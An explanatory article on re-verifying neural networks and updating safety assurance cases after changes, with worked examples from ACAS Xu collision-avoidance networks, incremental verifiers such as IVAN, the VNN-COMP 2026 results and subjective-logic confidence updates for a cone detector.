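Much of the research on such proofs uses ACAS Xu, a system that tells drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its developers worked out the best advice in advance and stored it in a table of scores, which was too large for existing aircraft computers. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a neural network to approximate the table and found that it performed as well in simulation. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, describe a version in which 45 small networks take up less than 3 megabytes, compared with more than 2 gigabytes for the table. (Networks are not the only option: *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) uses graphs of yes-or-no tests instead.)

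Each network handles one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. Its inputs are the other aircraft's distance, direction and relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The drone follows the advice with the lowest score.

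Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice somewhere between the tested points. Katz and colleagues therefore wrote down ten properties and tried to prove them. Property 3 requires that if another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching fast, the network never advises "clear of conflict". As a formula, for all inputs with

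1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

the scores must satisfy

s_clear > min(s_weak left, s_weak right, s_strong left, s_strong right).

Here ρ is the distance in feet, θ the direction of the other aircraft and ψ its relative heading, both in radians, and the speeds are in feet per second.

Their tool, Reluplex, took just under eight hours to prove property 3 for all 42 networks the property applies to. The ten properties together took about ten days of computing, excluding cases that timed out. Property 8 was false. It requires one network, in certain situations, either to repeat its previous advice, "weak left", or to advise "clear of conflict", and Reluplex found an input where the network did neither. The developers planned to fix this by retraining.

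Retraining that network invalidates every proof about it, but proofs about the other 44 networks still hold. Only five of the 186 combinations of a property and a network in the standard problem set involve the retrained network. If the system had used a single large network, the developers would have had to prove everything again.

### How a verifier splits a problem

A verifier is a program that either proves a neural network has a property or finds a counterexample, an input that violates the property. Many verifiers calculate a rough limit on the network's output over the whole range of inputs. If that limit is too loose to prove the property, they split the problem into smaller pieces and try again.

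Suppose a small network has one input x between −1 and 1 and two neurons, h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x). Its output is y = h₁ + h₂, and the property to prove is y ≤ 1.5. Each neuron can reach 1, so adding their separate limits gives y ≤ 2, which is too weak to prove the property. The neurons can't both reach 1 for the same x, but this calculation doesn't account for that.

The verifier then splits the range at zero. For positive x, h₂ is always 0, so y is at most 1. For negative x, h₁ is always 0, so y is again at most 1. The property holds on both halves, so it holds on the whole range. The proof took three calculations: one for the whole range, which failed, and one for each half.

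An ACAS Xu network has 300 such neurons, each of which can be on or off. Trying every combination would mean checking 2³⁰⁰ cases, but most proofs need only a small fraction of them. For property 3, the maximum depth of Reluplex's nested case splits averaged 22.

### Starting from the old proof's splits

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that saves the splits from the old proof and starts the new one from them. If engineers compress the tiny network and its output becomes 1.1h₁ + 0.9h₂, IVAN's approach would skip the calculation over the whole range and start with the two halves. The limits there are 1.1 and 0.9, so two calculations are enough. If the update instead changed the output to 1.6h₁ + 0.9h₂, the verifier would find the counterexample x = 1.

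IVAN reuses the old splits, but it checks every piece again on the new network and splits further where necessary. An unhelpful split can therefore waste time but can't make a false property look proved.

A proof that ends with n pieces takes 2n − 1 calculations, so skipping the n − 1 failed intermediate ones saves just under half. IVAN saves more by removing splits that hardly improved the old limits. In an example in the paper, a proof from scratch takes nine calculations, reusing all the splits takes five, and reusing only the helpful ones takes three.

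Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on ACAS Xu and on five networks that classify handwritten digits or small photographs. They compressed the networks to 16 or 8 bits, and in a separate test they changed the classifiers' weights at random. A speed-up below 1 means IVAN was slower than verifying the changed network from scratch.

| Change | Speed-up, ACAS Xu | Speed-up, image classifiers |
|---|---|---|
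| Compression to 16 bits | 9.5 | 1.87 to 4.43 |
| Compression to 8 bits | 3.1 | 1.25 to 2.02 |
| Random 2% change to weights | Not tested | 1.29 to 1.97 |
| Random 5% change to weights | Not tested | 0.57 to 1.57 |
| Random 10% change to weights | Not tested | 0.57 to 1.05 |

The gains shrink as the change grows because the old splits no longer suit the new network. Full retraining was not tested, but it would probably remove most of the benefit, because a neuron retrained from a new random start may compute something completely different, and splitting on it may no longer help. IVAN is therefore best suited to compression and light fine-tuning.

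Before deciding on an update, a maker could also calculate how large a change the old proof can withstand. Suppose the proof cleared its threshold by a margin m, and the signals entering the last layer never exceed a combined size of η. For a property about a single output, Ugare and colleagues show that the old splits still prove the property if the last layer's weights change by no more than m/η, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. With m = 2 and η = 50, the limit is 0.04. The result doesn't cover changes to earlier layers.

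### Reusing the limits on each layer

Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, reuse a different part of the old proof, the range of values that each layer can produce. After an update, they check whether each new layer still maps its old input range into its old output range. If all layers pass, the old conclusion still holds. Each check involves only one layer, so many computers can share the work.

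The method also applies when the network stays the same but the operating domain grows. In one example, two inputs that used to range from −1 to 1 can now reach 1.1. The old proof relied on a certain neuron staying at or below 12. A rough calculation for the larger range gives 12.4, which exceeds that limit, but an exact calculation for the first two layers gives a maximum of 6.2. The part of the old proof that covers the layers after that neuron therefore remains valid.

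Another shortcut uses a limit on how much the output can change as the input changes. If the output changes by at most 100 for each unit of input, and every new input lies within 0.02 of an old one, the output can move by at most 2. A proof that outputs for the old inputs stay between 1 and 8 then guarantees that outputs for the new inputs stay between −1 and 10, which is enough if anything from −10 to 10 is safe.

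Cheng and Yan tested their approach on a one-tenth-scale model car that used a camera to follow a track. Rechecking the same network on a wider range of inputs took 0.16 to 5.3 percent of the original verification time. Rechecking fine-tuned networks took 4.2 to 37.5 percent, if the separate checks ran in parallel. But they verified only the last part of the network and left the image-processing layers unchanged. The proof therefore started from recorded ranges of internal signals rather than from the camera images. If a check fails early in the network, engineers may have to repeat the entire proof.

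More recent work reuses information when the property being verified changes but the network doesn't. The method in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) saves combinations of splits that the verifier has already ruled out, so it doesn't have to explore them again for a related property. This could help a maker that wants to extend a locked model's operating domain.

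### The size of network within reach in 2026

Verifiers have improved a great deal since Reluplex. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 percent. The competition allowed 116 seconds for each of the 186 ACAS Xu problems, some of which had once taken days. It is therefore often practical to verify such small networks again from scratch, and reusing earlier proofs matters more for larger networks or for a maker with many versions to check.

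An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters. The competition's ordinary image classifiers had up to a few million, and its largest network, VGG16, had 138 million. The difficulty of verification also depends on the type of network. The competition's vision transformers had only two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters because transformers are hard to verify. Even small language models have billions of parameters.

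Many of these problems also concern a single image, and the task is typically to determine whether the network's answer stays the same when every pixel changes slightly. One photo classifier in the competition was 83.5 percent accurate, and a leading verifier could prove that its answers were correct and stable for 66.0 percent of test images. The verifier ran out of time on 6.6 percent, even with 1,000 seconds per image. On a wider version of the network, it ran out of time on 14.3 percent.

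Verifiers can also give wrong answers. The organisers counted at least one from eight of the thirteen tools, including one from the winner and 955 from an early prototype. The second-placed tool, which researchers at Stony Brook University had created in two months with an AI coding assistant, gave none. Because these tools change quickly, an assurance case needs to record which version of a verifier produced each proof. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that other software can check.

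### Behaviour that no property describes

A proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. At the speeds in property 3, two aircraft 1,800 feet apart and flying straight at each other would meet in less than a second. If the ranges in the broadest ACAS Xu property represent all possible inputs, property 3 covers about one forty-millionth of them by volume. Those inputs are unusually dangerous, so the property is more useful than its small coverage would imply, but it still leaves many inputs uncovered.

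Even within that region, property 3 rules out only the advisory "clear of conflict". After an update, a network could start advising the drone to turn towards the other aircraft and still satisfy the property. Repeating all the old proofs would not reveal this regression.

One remedy is to compare the two versions directly. Ugare and colleagues describe ReluDiff, a tool that calculates how far the outputs of an old and a new network can differ. If it proves that no score changes by more than ε anywhere in the operating domain, the advice cannot have changed on any input where the old network's best score was ahead of the next by more than 2ε. The competition's new format for writing properties can refer to several networks at once, which should make such comparisons easier to express. But engineers usually update a network to change its behaviour, so they have to specify where the new version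 may differ and by how much.

Properties to prove are harder to write for cameras than for collision-avoidance tables, because nobody has a formula that is true of exactly the images that contain a pedestrian. Zheng and colleagues point out that safety requirements concern objects and their positions, not pixels, and that a proof about a model helps only if engineers connect it to the requirements of the whole system. A proof that a detector's answers are stable also doesn't show that they were correct.

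Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but Ladner and colleagues warn that rounding can determine results very close to a boundary. A new processor can therefore weaken a proof whose margin is smaller than the rounding error.

### Tracing a change through an assurance case

Proofs are only one kind of evidence in an assurance case. In 2001, the York safety researchers Tim Kelly and John McDermid described a systematic way to update the rest of the case. They drew the argument as a diagram of linked claims, evidence and assumptions, and followed the links from whatever had changed.

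A simplified argument for a hypothetical drone with ACAS Xu might look like this:

- **Main claim:** the drone keeps clear of other aircraft
  - **Claim 1:** it chooses the right advice
    - Evidence: proofs about the networks
    - Evidence: simulated encounters
    - Assumption: in a strong turn, the drone changes direction by at least 3 degrees per second
  - **Claim 2:** it turns as advised
    - Evidence: flight tests
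  - **Claim 3:** it measures the positions of other aircraft accurately
    - Evidence: sensor tests

Suppose the maker fits a heavier battery and the drone can now turn at only 2.5 degrees per second. This makes the assumption under claim 1 false, even though no software has changed. The simulations relied on that assumption, so their results no longer apply. The table compares this change with compressing the networks.

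| Part of the argument | Compressed networks | Heavier battery |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the networks | Repeat, starting from the old splits | Still valid |
| Simulated encounters | Repeat | Repeat with slower turns |
| Flight tests | Still valid | Repeat |
| Sensor tests | Still valid if timing is unaffected | Still valid |
| Assumption about turning | Still true | False |

With the heavier battery, the proofs remain mathematically correct but support claim 1 less well. They show that the networks give the advice the engineers wanted for a drone that turns at 3 degrees per second. That advice may come too late for a drone that turns more slowly. An engineer who looked only for evidence that mentions the battery would miss this problem.

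The links show where a change might matter, and an engineer must then decide whether it does. If the drone could turn at 3.4 degrees per second before the change and 3.1 after it, the assumption would still be true and the engineer could stop following that link. Cheng and Yan's method stops for the same reason when a layer's values stay within their old range.

### Monitoring assumptions and renewing evidence

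Monitoring data can also update an assurance case while the system is in use. Researchers call this a dynamic assurance case. The hypothetical drone could measure its turn rate and report when a strong turn fell below 3 degrees per second. This would detect a slow decline from worn motors, which would not appear in any change request.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) combines monitoring of assumptions with selective renewal of evidence. Engineers label the claims in an argument with the assumption to monitor, the confidence the claim needs and the work required to replace its evidence. If a monitor detects a violation of the assumption, the software reopens the claim.

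After an update, the framework sorts claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. Engineers then plan new proofs, simulations or manual reviews for the invalid and uncertain ones, considering cost and how critical each claim is. This part of the framework is based on ReASSURE, an earlier method that finds the parts of a case affected by an update or a persistent alarm and uses cost labels to decide which evidence to renew first. Running quick checks first makes sense, because if a one-hour proof fails, a three-week flight test of the same release would be pointless.

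Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part of the framework that works before a system enters service. They tried it on a scenario in which a robot measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store, slowing down above one radiation level and stopping above a higher one. A program called PRISM calculates the probabilities of different outcomes from a mathematical model of the robot, and when its results change, a plug-in rewrites the matching part of the argument. Engineers still have to link results from a second verification tool by hand. The monitoring and the renewal of evidence after updates have been designed but not built, so the trial doesn't show how well they would work on a real robot.

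The automatic updates also depend on the mathematical model. If somebody fits different wheels without changing the model, PRISM will keep producing the same results and the argument will look up to date.

### Updating confidence with subjective logic

In an argument without numbers, a monitor can only refute a claim or leave it alone. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, instead raise or lower confidence in a claim as data arrive. Subjective logic divides an opinion about a claim into belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u), which add up to 1. With r observations in favour and s against,

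b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2) and u = 2/(r + s + 2).

The 2 represents the lack of knowledge at the start. With no observations, u is 1, and it shrinks as evidence accumulates.

Their example is a detector that finds traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before release, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. The researchers then add some uncertainty by hand because the test data might not represent real roads, but the calculations below don't include this addition.

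While the car drives, a monitor examines ten images at a time. An image counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. If three of the ten images are violations, the opinion from these ten images has a disbelief of 3/(7 + 3 + 2), or 0.25.

Simply adding these ten observations to the old ones would lower belief only from 0.956 to 0.955. Herd and colleagues think this drop is too small for a safety problem, so they add a penalty that moves some belief to disbelief in proportion to the window's disbelief. If the penalty moves 25% of the belief, belief falls to 0.955 × 0.75, or 0.716.

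Belief recovers much more slowly. Ten images without a violation would raise it only from 0.716 to 0.717. Returning to 0.95 would take about 11,500 such images, or 19 minutes of driving at ten images per second.

Herd and colleagues tested the method in a driving simulator with an off-the-shelf detector. Confidence dropped when some cones hid others from view, and slowly recovered. In a short night scene, much of the uncertainty remained because there were few observations. The simulator provided every cone's true position, so the monitor could count the misses exactly. A real car would need another way to detect a missed cone, such as a laser scanner or a later image taken from closer up.

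The penalty pushes belief far below the observed rate, so a belief of 0.716 does not mean that the detector finds 71.6 percent of cones. Belief also depends on the length of the window. If the same three violations fell in a window of 30 images, belief would drop only to about 0.87. Successive images usually show the same cones, so ten good images are much weaker evidence than ten separate encounters. The method assumes that windows are independent, and Herd and colleagues plan to relax this assumption.

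They reply that the method is meant to respond quickly to safety problems, not to reproduce standard statistics. The figures make most sense as a prompt to investigate. They suggest acting only when a drop lasts for a set time, to avoid overreacting. A maker could also keep the ordinary counts alongside the penalised figure, so that nobody confuses the two.

Subjective logic doesn't determine how much evidence from an old release can count toward a new one. If the maker retrains the cone detector, the results from the 2,440 test cones measure the old model's performance. The maker can discard those results or give them less weight, but it has to justify the weight, as it would for miles a robotaxi drove on earlier software.

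### Missing links and the cost of upkeep

When engineers renew only the parts of a safety argument affected by a change, they rely on the recorded links between parts to identify those parts. For example, if nobody recorded that the simulations assumed a certain turn rate, a heavier battery would appear to affect only the flight tests.

A maker can treat every uncertain link as affected, but this may mean repeating nearly everything. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a survey that found existing methods of change impact analysis too pessimistic, which suggests they already cause unnecessary work. The maker can also check the links by repeating a random sample of the tests marked "still valid". If 5 percent of those tests would now fail, a maker who repeated 60 of them would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one failure. A failure would show the maker where a link is missing.

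The same survey found that upkeep is mostly manual, expensive and prone to error. Automation should help with routine results, such as new proofs after a network is compressed, but there is little evidence about how well it works over a long service life. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of tools for monitoring, auditing and documenting machine-learning systems. Many proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them in realistic use or over long periods.

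Automation can also produce an always-current argument that, like the Nimrod safety case, hardly anyone reads. A short list of what changed, which claims are now in doubt and who has to decide about them would probably be more useful to a reviewer than a complete diagram regenerated after every update.
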